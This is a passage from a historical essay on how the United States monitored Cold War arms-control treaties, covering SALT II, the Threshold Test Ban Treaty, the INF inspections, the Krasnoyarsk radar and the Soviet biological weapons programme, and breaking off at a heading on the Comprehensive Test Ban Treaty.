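Kissinger's scientific advisers, the State Department, the arms control agency and an outside committee under John McCloy all believed that American intelligence could safely monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors. McCloy complained to Nixon that the inspection condition exposed the government to the charge of making an unreasonable offer. The Pentagon doubted that it could reliably monitor Soviet missile defences, and it wanted MIRVs to overwhelm them, but inspecting missiles for extra warheads would not have settled that doubt. Kissinger later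 explained the decision in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay in Time, and did not list verification among the reasons. He wrote that the government was reluctant to give up the one new offensive programme that had funding during the Vietnam War, doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and thought Moscow had ignored its hints about a ban.

Nixon's instruction can be read more mildly, as treating on-site inspection as a bargaining chip. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record him saying in 1969 that the Americans should raise inspection and "if you give it away get something for it". But the White House never traded it for a ban. A former American negotiator told the broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have accepted a ban on tests, even with the United States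 ahead, and that Kissinger would not let the delegation find out. Nobody can be sure the officials were right, so the evidence that the White House prevented a ban is much weaker than the evidence of what it wanted.

The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in the summer of 1973. A few months earlier, Kissinger had warned Nixon that unlimited Soviet deployment could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. The next treaty would have to limit warheads, which satellites could not count.

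### What SALT II limited

Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It was to run until the end of 1985. Each side could have up to 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers, so the Soviet Union would have to scrap about 250. No more than 1,320 of these could be bombers with long-range cruise missiles or launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. No more than 1,200 could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, and no more than 820 of those launchers could be on land. Each side could introduce only one new type of intercontinental missile. A protocol lasting to the end of 1981 also barred both sides from deploying mobile intercontinental missiles, or ground-launched and sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres.

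Negotiators dealt with the hidden warheads with counting rules. If either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, whatever it actually carried. The same principle applied to launchers. American satellites photographed the silo or tube before a test, and all other launchers of that design then counted towards the limit. The treaty also banned single-warhead launchers that looked the same. A similar rule set the number of warheads each missile counted as carrying. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, counted as carrying ten, and a simulated warhead release in a test counted as a real one.

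These rules let each side check two things it could observe with radar and cameras, instead of one it could not determine by satellite. They probably overcounted some missiles, but they made it unnecessary to send anyone to look inside. The only way left to cheat was to put multiple warheads on a missile that had never flown with them, and few generals would rely on such a weapon.

The table mostly follows the Mershon Center's assessment. The doubts about new missiles and the SS-16 also reflect what critics said.

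| What the agreement limited | Main evidence | How well the United States could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Silos, submarine tubes and heavy bombers | Satellite photographs | Well |
| Launchers for multiple-warhead missiles | Flight tests and the counting rules | Well |
| Warheads per missile | Radar, ships and aircraft near the impact area | Well |
| New types of land-based missile | Telemetry, radar and photographs | Less surely after the loss of the Iranian posts |
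| The banned SS-16 mobile missile | Photographs and flight tests | Disputed, because the permitted SS-20 used its first two stages and the same launcher |
| The Backfire bomber | Factory monitoring and intercepted signals | Production well, range poorly |
| Cruise missile range and type of warhead | Flight tests and outside appearance | Poorly |

SALT II's verification was weakest for cruise missiles. A military could trust one without testing it at full range, and a nuclear cruise missile looks like a conventional one from outside. Supporters replied that the Soviet Union was about ten years behind in cruise missile technology and could not exploit this weakness before the limits expired. That was a reasonable answer for SALT II, but it would not have worked for a longer treaty.

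The Mershon Center also estimated the chance that a secret weapons programme would go undetected. A new missile has to go through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, it would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time, again assuming the chances are independent. The paper conceded that the Soviet Union might secretly deploy 100 missiles of an existing type. That is about 4 per cent of the 2,250 ceiling, but 100 SS-18s would carry 1,000 warheads.

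### The Iranian posts and coded telemetry

The fiercest technical argument was over how to define a new missile. Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) explains that changing certain characteristics of an existing missile by more than 5 per cent, up or down, made it a new type. Moscow had wanted to be allowed to shrink a missile by 12 per cent before it counted as new. The Americans objected that a smaller missile using newer technology could be more lethal than the one it replaced.

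Much of the evidence came from telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a test. A rocket's thrust depends on how fast it burns fuel and how fast the exhaust leaves. Dividing the thrust by the acceleration, after a correction for gravity, gives the missile's mass. An analyst who could read the fuel flow and acceleration could therefore estimate the missile's launch weight and how much it could carry.

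Until early 1979 the CIA collected this information at two posts in northern Iran, across the border from the Soviet test range at Tyuratam. Their radars and receivers could follow a missile at low altitude, soon after launch. The Iranian revolution closed both posts. American stations in Turkey were older and farther away. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said in Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* (1979) that the Caucasus Mountains blocked signals from the early part of the flight.

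The administration planned to make up for the loss of the Iranian posts with better equipment in Turkey, U-2 aircraft and satellites. One of Carter's aides told Newsweek, "It doesn't get it all back, but it's sufficient." The Press' *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears* (1979) reported that officials also released data showing that the United States had tracked an SS-18 from Tyuratam to the Pacific coast without those posts. But tracking a missile's flight is much easier than measuring a 5 per cent change in the missile.

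Suppose that analysts could estimate a missile's launch weight to within 10 per cent from one test. They could not reliably detect a 5 per cent change from that test alone. Harold Brown, by then defence secretary, told senators that a new missile needed 20 to 30 test flights. Averaging the estimates from 25 tests would reduce the error to about 2 per cent if the errors were random. But it would not remove an error that affected every estimate in the same way, such as one caused by a wrong assumption about the engine.

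Encryption threatened the same measurements. The Soviet Union had already encoded telemetry from the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that SALT did not limit. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), American analysts later decoded it and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, it could have reached intercontinental range. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry unless this impeded verification. The two governments could disagree about whether it did, and if the United States complained about a particular signal, Moscow would learn which signals the analysts needed.

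The Soviet side also used verification as a bargaining tool. Krass reports that Moscow apparently offered a limited ban on encryption in exchange for a total ban on cruise missiles, in which the United States was far ahead. He thought the Soviets were probably also genuinely worried about telling nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones.

### The critics

Senator Jake Garn, a Utah Republican on the Intelligence Committee, argued against the treaty in a 1979 speech, *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*. He said a U-2 could not carry an antenna large enough to replace the Iranian equipment, and that the United States could not recover the lost capability before 1984, a year before the treaty expired. A former CIA clerk had also sold the Soviet Union the manual for the KH-11, one of the most advanced American satellites, for $3,000.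 A country that knows when a satellite will pass overhead and what it can detect can hide things before it arrives.

Garn also accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 1972 agreements. Some of his examples were much weaker than others. Satellites had spotted about 150 unexplained silos in 1973. The Soviet Union said they were launch control centres, and in 1977 the United States accepted that the Soviets were using them for that purpose. The Soviet Union was also late in dismantling 41 old launchers, but it admitted the delay before Washington raised it and agreed not to begin sea trials of more missile submarines until it had dismantled them.

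The SS-19 was a more serious matter. The 1972 agreement barred each side from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Americans announced their own definition, based on the largest existing light missile, which had a volume of about 70 cubic metres. The Soviet Union then put the SS-19, at about 100 cubic metres, into silos built for a smaller missile. The agreement limited increases in silo dimensions to 15 per cent, but increasing both depth and diameter by that much enlarges the volume by 52 per cent (1.15³ = 1.52). The United States had detected the new missile easily but could not point to a clear violation of the agreement's text.

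Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements, applied their lesson to SALT II when he told the Intelligence Committee that there was no foundation for judging compliance without precise definitions. This was probably the critics' best argument, because better satellites could not make up for imprecise terms. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) partly supported his view. It found that negotiators had left some provisions imprecise because of trade-offs and because both governments wanted to protect their own weapons programmes. Some of the vagueness that critics blamed on weak bargaining therefore benefited the Pentagon.

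Distrust of official assurances was already high, partly because in 1976 Team B, a panel of outside analysts, had accused the CIA of underestimating Soviet strength and intentions. Garn also used a version of the maxim Krass quotes, saying nobody knew how successful Soviet concealment had been, "because we won't find the good ones".

Garn also objected to much else in the treaty. He complained that Carter had proposed limiting the Soviet Union to 150 SS-18s and then accepted 308, and that the range limits on cruise missiles favoured a country with fewer cities near the sea. He thought American defence spending was too low, and he refused to consider the treaty apart from Soviet conduct in Africa and Asia. He called verification even more critical than the terms he disliked, and he offered to help restore the lost capability. But he had already said that those terms were flawed enough to defeat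 the treaty, so new listening posts would probably not have won his vote. Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger, writing opposite Bennett, was just as open, arguing that a bad agreement would still be bad if the United States could verify all of it. Bennett accused opponents of exploiting verification as "a clever tactic for defeating the treaty". In the Heritage Foundation's collection of arguments for and against SALT II, verification comes last of fifteen.

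Senator John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and former astronaut, is much harder to accuse of using verification as a pretext. He supported arms control, wanted to vote for SALT II and had spent hundreds of hours studying how to verify it. In April 1979 he said he absolutely would not vote for the treaty unless he was sure the United States could adequately monitor Soviet tests. That month he planned to propose remedies in a speech at a submarine launch. Carter, who was still negotiating the treaty, talked to him by phone for half an hour and persuaded him to leave them out.

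By July Glenn was considering three reservations. One urged Moscow not to encrypt telemetry, and another required the administration to tell Congress when it complained to the Soviet Union about possible cheating. The third required advance notice of every intercontinental missile test and would probably have meant reopening negotiations. With notice, the United States could move ships, aircraft and satellites into position, making up for some of the monitoring it had lost in Iran. The United States already gave such notice of its own tests. Glenn's proposal was specific and directly addressed the problem, although State Department officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

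### The hearings of 1979

Brown told senators in July that it was inconceivable that the Soviet Union could develop, test and deploy a new intercontinental missile without the United States noticing. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, was more careful in an unclassified CIA letter (1979) to the Foreign Relations Committee. He said that intelligence agencies could monitor most provisions well enough to be confident that cheating would not bring a substantial strategic advantage. They could not monitor a few provisions that well, but he thought the risks would make cheating on them unattractive. Senators had less reason to defer to him on this second judgement, which was about Soviet psychology rather than evidence.

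The Intelligence Committee published its findings in October. It had high or fairly high confidence in monitoring most of the numerical limits, and moderate to high confidence for most limits on the quality of weapons. It had low confidence for some provisions, which it did not name publicly. It added that these ratings did not measure how much the uncertainties mattered militarily. The committee also found that the treaty would make Soviet forces easier to monitor, because without it the Soviet Union could conceal whatever it liked.

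All the members, including Garn, accepted these findings. Mohr (1979), in *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact*, reported a widespread assumption in the Senate that the committee had softened the text to satisfy the treaty's opponents. The committee drew no conclusion on whether verification was adequate, but the White House announced the same day that the findings supported its view that verification was adequate.

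In late July, *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reported a growing belief that the United States could adequately verify the treaty, and that the debate was partly shifting towards demands for more defence spending as a condition of approval. Opponents may have been replacing one demand with another as their earlier concerns were met, but this seems to vary by senator.

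Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, wanted defence spending to rise by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Marsh does not report that Nunn ever made verification a condition, so there is no sign that he had changed his demands. Joseph Biden of Delaware and James Exon of Nebraska decided that the treaty was verifiable. Malcolm Toon, the departing ambassador to Moscow, had doubted this, but he changed his mind and announced his support. Glenn still had doubts, and in October he complained that monitoring depended too much on systems still in development.

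Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, questioned verification in March, decided by July that the treaty was verifiable, and still intended to vote against it. Verification therefore cannot have been his main reason for opposing the treaty. But he is unlikely to have been using it as a pretext, because he announced that he no longer held the objection.

Senators with different objections can together block a treaty. In April Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, counted 50 senators for SALT II or leaning that way, 30 against or leaning against, and 20 undecided, according to Time. Supporters needed 17 of the undecided senators, while opponents needed only four. Satisfying Glenn might have brought over several undecided senators who trusted his judgement, but the administration would still have had to satisfy Nunn. In the autumn some senators also refused to vote for the treaty unless the Soviet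 Union withdrew a brigade from Cuba. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, would not schedule a vote until Carter had shown the Senate his military spending plans.

In November the Foreign Relations Committee voted 9 to 6 to recommend the treaty, with Glenn voting against. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to put off the debate. The full Senate never voted on SALT II, so no roll call can show whether doubts about verification would have defeated it.

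## The Reagan years, when strict demands were accepted, 1981 to 1992

Before he became president, Ronald Reagan attacked SALT II for its weak verification. His administration then replaced the 1970s standard of "adequate" verification with one it called "effective" verification. The Heritage Foundation said the new standard was more stringent and emphasized on-site inspection. The administration decided that neither SALT II nor the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited the size of underground nuclear tests, met the new standard.

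### What "effective" meant

Paul Nitze, a critic of SALT II who became Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the best-known definition of effective verification at Senate hearings in 1988. Hafemeister quotes it in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. If the other side exceeded a treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect the violation in time to respond effectively and so deny the other side the benefit.

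Carter had promised Congress almost the same thing in 1979. Nitze's wording adds little except the explicit aim of denying a violator any gain. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added a stricter requirement, that monitoring should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. But Panofsky, in *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban*, still wrote of "adequate or effective" verification as if the two were one standard.

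Krass, in the *Conclusion* to his SIPRI book, thought the real difference was in military doctrine. Officials in the 1970s mostly believed that small changes in two enormous arsenals did not matter, while Reagan's officials saw value in even a marginal advantage. Two people could therefore accept Nitze's definition and still disagree about whether 100 hidden missiles were militarily significant. This gives the change some substance, but it also means that the verdict could change without new evidence. Krass points out that Nixon, Ford and Carter had all reported good Soviet compliance with SALT, and that the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

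### Anti-satellite weapons

The administration claimed that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Krass suspected that this claim, like some others, was a pretext, since many of the officials involved opposed any such ban. The administration and its critics were both partly right about the technical question, because they were judging different bans. The United States was developing a small missile that a fighter aircraft could launch at a satellite. Satellites could not show how many of these missiles a country had in its hangars, and Krass listed them among the weapons that most threatened to outpace monitoring. But he thought a ban on testing them would be simple to verify, because a test has to take place in space, where the other country's radars can follow it. As with multiple warheads in 1969, monitoring would be easy before a country finished its tests and very hard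 afterwards, so the difficulty of verification was a reason to negotiate quickly.

Sceptics could reply that the Soviet Union had already tested an interceptor, and that a few hidden weapons might matter when each country depended on a small number of satellites. This was a serious objection, though it was partly about who was ahead. The administration also did not refuse to talk. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), it quickly accepted a Soviet proposal for talks on space weapons in June 1984, but wanted to discuss nuclear missiles as well, and the Soviet Union would not agree. The charge of bad faith is weaker here than against Nixon, whose private instructions survive.

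### The 150-kiloton limit

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Concern about verification had little to do with the choice of limit. Van Der Vink and Paine report that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, before the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits.

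The limit did not take effect until 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads. The United States used the time to test warheads for its next generation of missiles. Carter then withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a comprehensive ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions ruling it out. Both governments said they kept to the limit anyway.

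An explosion of 150 kilotons is easy to detect anywhere in the world, but its exact size is harder to measure. Seismologists start from the magnitude of the seismic waves and work back to the yield with a formula:

*m* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias

Here *m* is the magnitude and *q* is the yield in kilotons. *A* and *B* come from past tests of known yield, and the bias term corrects for the rock beneath a particular test site. The Americans had based their formula largely on tests in Nevada, where hot, deep rock absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs less, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal there. American seismologists knew about this effect by the mid-1960s. In 1965 the United States fired an 80-kiloton test called Longshot in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

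In 1976 the air force unit that monitored Soviet tests began to report yields well over the limit. Carter's officials protested privately, and the Soviet Union denied the violations. In 1977 the unit's scientific panel agreed that its formula for estimating yields needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating the yield of a Soviet test.

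Because magnitude is a logarithm, correcting half of the bias leaves the square root of the original error. Suppose the uncorrected formula made Soviet tests look three times their actual size. The half-corrected formula would make them look about 1.7 times their actual size, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be 260. A deliberately high estimate is poor evidence that an enemy has broken a treaty, though military planners may reasonably prefer one for their own purposes.

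### The cheating charges

The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that government agencies split three to three. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary's office believed the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie by making the charge. Hafemeister thinks politics distorted the process, because Gorbachev had stopped testing for a year and a half and was pressing the United States to do the same.

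In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. A few estimates of the tests' yields were still above 150 kilotons after the best correction, but no more of them than random error would produce.

Officials misread that random error too. The government put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings from a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300. Robert Barker, who led the American team in the testing talks, told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. This was possible, but a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of reading 150 or lower. It has an even chance of reading above 300, while a legal test would read that high only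 about one time in 40. If a state fired five 300-kiloton tests, the chance of all five reading below 300 would be about 3 per cent, assuming the errors are independent.

Barker had a better argument about military significance. Most Soviet intercontinental missiles by then carried warheads of about 500 kilotons, and he said that even occasional tests at 300 to 450 kilotons would help develop such warheads. But American officials assumed that the Soviet Union had tested its large warheads before 1976, as the United States had.

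In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and that this was why the government said violations were likely. He was treating a lack of proof that the Soviet Union had complied as evidence that it had cheated. To defend a missile treaty, the same administration was then using Nitze's definition, which required only that the United States be able to catch significant cheating in time to respond.

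### CORRTEX and the joint experiments

Reagan wanted to renegotiate the treaty's verification terms to include an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. Analysts estimate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

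The administration expected CORRTEX to measure yields to within a factor of 1.3, against a factor of two for seismology, but the comparison favoured CORRTEX. The 1.3 figure applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock that the Americans had tested in. The figure for seismology assumed measuring only one type of wave, recorded outside the Soviet Union, from a site where the Americans did not know the true yield of any explosion. Combining three independent types of measurement would reduce seismology's factor to about 1.5, and calibrating with explosions of known yield would remove most of the bias. With CORRTEX, at a depth of about 700 metres, an error of one metre in measuring the distance to the explosion changed the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

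The 1974 treaty already provided for calibration. Each side was to give the other the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The United States would not ratify because it could not measure Soviet yields accurately enough, so it did not receive the data that would have improved its measurements.

CORRTEX was also useless against secret tests, since someone has to drill the hole beside the device beforehand. It could help enforce a limit on announced tests but not a ban on all tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post and opposed a test ban, wrote in 1988 that some in the government regarded these limitations "as virtues". The more time negotiators spent on methods irrelevant to a complete ban, he explained, the easier it would be to hold off demands for one. Opponents of an agreement rarely describe this tactic so openly.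 White House officials privately told *Scientific American* that they hoped to divert attention from the supporters of a ban.

The administration's response to offers of better data supports the same conclusion. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The following year members of Congress proposed 12 government stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the proposal while complaining that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet tests. Paine worked for the environmental group, so he was not a neutral source. But the Office of Technology Assessment reached the same technical conclusions, and Hafemeister, who worked inside the government, formed a similar view of the motives.

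Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments* credits the private stations with prompting the two governments to run their own experiments. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists watched as Americans used CORRTEX to measure an explosion in Nevada. The readings, 155 to 163 kilotons, were over the treaty limit, but the State Department announced that the test had complied. According to the Soviet news agency, distant Soviet seismographs had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. If that figure was right, CORRTEX was well within its stated error. But American officials had accused the Soviet Union of violations on similar evidence.

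On 14 September the scientists repeated the experiment at Semipalatinsk. Reagan said in a statement (Reagan Library 1988) that the two tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. Hafemeister believes that these measurements gave the government the political cover to drop its charge, although seismologists had already worked out the right correction. By February 1990 President Bush's report on Soviet compliance no longer called the violations "likely". The two governments completed new verification protocols that year, and the Senate approved the treaty by 98 to 0 on 25 September.

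The American demand for CORRTEX was therefore attainable, and when the Soviet Union met it, American support for the treaty followed. By that test the objection was sincere. But von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) noted in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* that the Reagan administration had rejected a comprehensive ban as undesirable for the foreseeable future, with the support of the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories. Bush's officials said they would not consider further limits until the new protocols had been in operation for an unspecified period. The United States carried out about 220 underground tests in the 14 years between the limit taking effect and the Senate's vote. Quicker ratification probably would not have persuaded Reagan to stop testing, but his officials would have been arguing about whether to test at all rather than about how to measure 150 kilotons.

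### Inspectors anytime, anywhere

The other major case began in 1977, when the Soviet Union started deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy American missiles in response while also negotiating limits. In 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the two countries would eliminate all such missiles. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive, and talks resumed in March 1985.

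In March 1987 the United States presented its verification terms for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact* reported that they included inspections and a permanent presence at key installations. The Americans also wanted short-notice "challenge" inspections of factories and missile sites they suspected of hiding forbidden weapons. Time magazine gave the notice period as 24 hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* described a plan, still under consideration, for two hours' notice and six teams of 100 inspectors stationed in the other country.

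According to Time, some hard-liners saw these terms as a way to make the Soviet Union reject the treaty. But Gorbachev accepted the idea. The National Security Archive (2019), which published records of the talks, reports that this surprised the Americans. It also reports that in April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more thorough verification than Washington was ready for. That summer his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed extremely strict inspections of missile sites and factories.

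The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had already begun to resist the American plan because they feared that the Soviet Union might agree to it. William Colby had foreseen the problem in his remark about Soviet colonels at Lockheed. A Pentagon official told Time that the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant "drove our people up the wall". Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington, said nobody had thought seriously about what such inspections would mean for American facilities.

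On 24 August 1987 the United States narrowed its demand for short-notice inspections to a handful of declared sites chosen in advance. The Heritage Foundation reported that Washington had also withdrawn its demand for continuous monitoring of missile plants. The final treaty restored continuous monitoring at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, but did not give inspectors the right to search anywhere they liked.

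The administration said that the tougher inspections had become unnecessary because Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate the missiles worldwide. This argument has some merit. Under the previous plan, each side would have kept missiles carrying up to 100 warheads outside Europe, so an inspector who found a missile would have had to work out whether it was permitted. Under a complete ban, any missile found after the deadline would be a violation. The ban also covered flight tests, so a hidden force would become less reliable over time.

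Nitze gave another reason in a speech on 15 December 1987, a week after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. The text is in a file released as the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only "anytime, anywhere" inspections with no right of refusal offered any hope of ruling that out, he said, and it was not in American interests to let Soviet inspectors do the same in the United States. He thought the treaty was safe without such inspections because the United States would notice if the Soviet Union tested hidden missiles, trained troops to use them or maintained bases for them. Without testing, training and bases, he argued, the missiles would not be a militarily significant force.

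That was a sound argument, but Carter's officials had argued much the same about SALT II. Some conservatives noticed that the administration had lowered its demands. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation complained that the new terms did "not guarantee that the Soviets won't cheat", and Senator Orrin Hatch predicted an outcry for stronger measures. No inspection could have met Hackett's standard, and his foundation wrote that month that even a right of prompt access to any suspect facility might be insufficient.

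The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Jesse Helms, who expected massive Soviet cheating, voted against it, but Hatch did not. By late July, American inspectors had carried out about 50 inspections and Soviet inspectors 13, according to an account published by the FAS. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet*, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692.

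The treaty's inspections missed some Soviet-made missiles. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping SS-23s, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. The American government, which had not known, concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. Hafemeister adds that American negotiators had not asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's own Pershing missiles, which carried American warheads. The 72 missiles were few compared with the number the Soviet Union destroyed, and by then its alliance was falling apart. But they were outside the sites inspectors could visit, the kind of gap Hackett had worried about.

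### Demands that invite refusal

American proposals on chemical weapons ran into the same problem. In 1984 Vice-President Bush presented a draft treaty under which each state would open all its military, government-owned and government-controlled facilities to inspection at short notice. The burden would have fallen much more heavily on the Soviet Union, where the state owned practically every factory, than on the United States, where private companies owned most of them. Moscow promptly condemned the plan as espionage. By the end of 1987, however, it had agreed in principle to challenge inspections with no right of refusal. Nitze then listed protecting sensitive information unrelated to chemical weapons among the problems negotiators still had to solve.

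A government can demand almost unlimited access with little risk as long as it is sure that the other side will refuse. It need not ask its own arms companies or intelligence agencies whether they could accept the same inspections. If the other side agrees, those companies and agencies raise their objections all at once, as they did in 1987. The late objections suggest that the people who wrote the demand had not expected to carry it out, but do not prove that they wanted to prevent a treaty. Time did not name the hard-liners it described, and careless drafting would have produced the same embarrassment.

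Sceptics can also draw a more favourable lesson, that persistence can win demands that once seemed unattainable. In 1979 few people would have believed that American inspectors would soon live beside a Soviet missile plant. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credited American persistence and NATO's unity with bringing the Soviet Union round to the zero option, and one could say the same about inspection. If Reagan had treated earlier Soviet refusals as final, he might have settled for a weaker treaty.

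Soviet records suggest that Gorbachev had his own reasons. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop making a missile treaty depend on limits to American missile defences. Yakovlev argued that Moscow needed a major initiative to get any agreement before Reagan left office, and that such a move would offset the damage to its image from resuming nuclear tests. The Politburo agreed the next day. American firmness may still have helped, but it had produced little under Gorbachev's predecessors. Whether a demand is attainable can depend on who governs the other country, so a refusal in one decade does not prove that the demand was made in bad faith.

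The president's wishes mattered at least as much. Reagan wanted a missile treaty, and his administration gave up the strictest inspections when they became awkward. He did not want a comprehensive test ban, and his administration turned down seismic stations that would have reduced the uncertainty it complained about.

### Krasnoyarsk

The sceptics were right that the Soviet Union cheated. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help direct interceptors against incoming missiles, so the rule barred either side from preparing a national defence under the guise of early warning. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to the Heritage Foundation, it stood about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inward across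 some 2,250 miles of Soviet territory.

American intelligence missed the Krasnoyarsk radar for about 18 months because nobody was looking there. After satellites found it in 1983, Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking objects in space. Spring (1999), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Shevardnadze admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the ABM Treaty.

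Hafemeister calls Krasnoyarsk a clear violation but not a militarily significant one, because the radar would have been little help in shooting down American missiles. Satellites also found it before it was finished. Monitoring therefore met the adequate standard, partly because the treaty's rule about location and direction was precise, whereas the SS-19 had been allowed under a vague limit on "heavy" missiles.

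But detection met only half of the standard. The United States spent six years trying to get the Soviet Union to admit the violation and observed the treaty throughout. In 1988, American delegates still had instructions to seek the radar's dismantling, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*. Spring saw this as proof that the United States virtually never leaves an arms control treaty, even when it has good reason to. More inspectors would not have solved that problem. Governments also need to decide in advance how they would respond to a violation.

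### The hidden biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger and more dangerous. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

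The anthrax leak that Ifft describes took place at Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but outside scientists argued about the cause for years. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

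Supporters of arms control had misjudged this treaty badly. The US arms control agency saw little need for inspections in 1976, as did a Soviet commentary, which claimed that biological weapons could "be controlled without particular difficulty". In 1985, Krass took this similarity as an encouraging sign that the superpowers' views were converging. But the Soviet Union was secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its leaders evidently did not share the American view that the weapons were useless, so a judgement about military significance can go wrong if it is based only on what one's own generals would want.

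The secret Soviet programme does not show that the United States would have been safer without the convention. Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required little more of the country, and without the ban the Soviet Union could have built the same programme openly. The convention also let Western governments press Gorbachev and Yeltsin about a broken promise once they had discovered the programme.

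Inspection would have been harder than counting missiles, since much of the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. But visits by British and American specialists to several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 suggest that inspections would have been of some use. The specialists knew which buildings to ask for because Pasechnik had told their governments where to look. Their hosts obstructed them and lied, but they still left convinced that the Soviet Union had been developing weapons. The United States nevertheless rejected a proposed system of inspections for the convention in 2001.

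## The Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 to 1999

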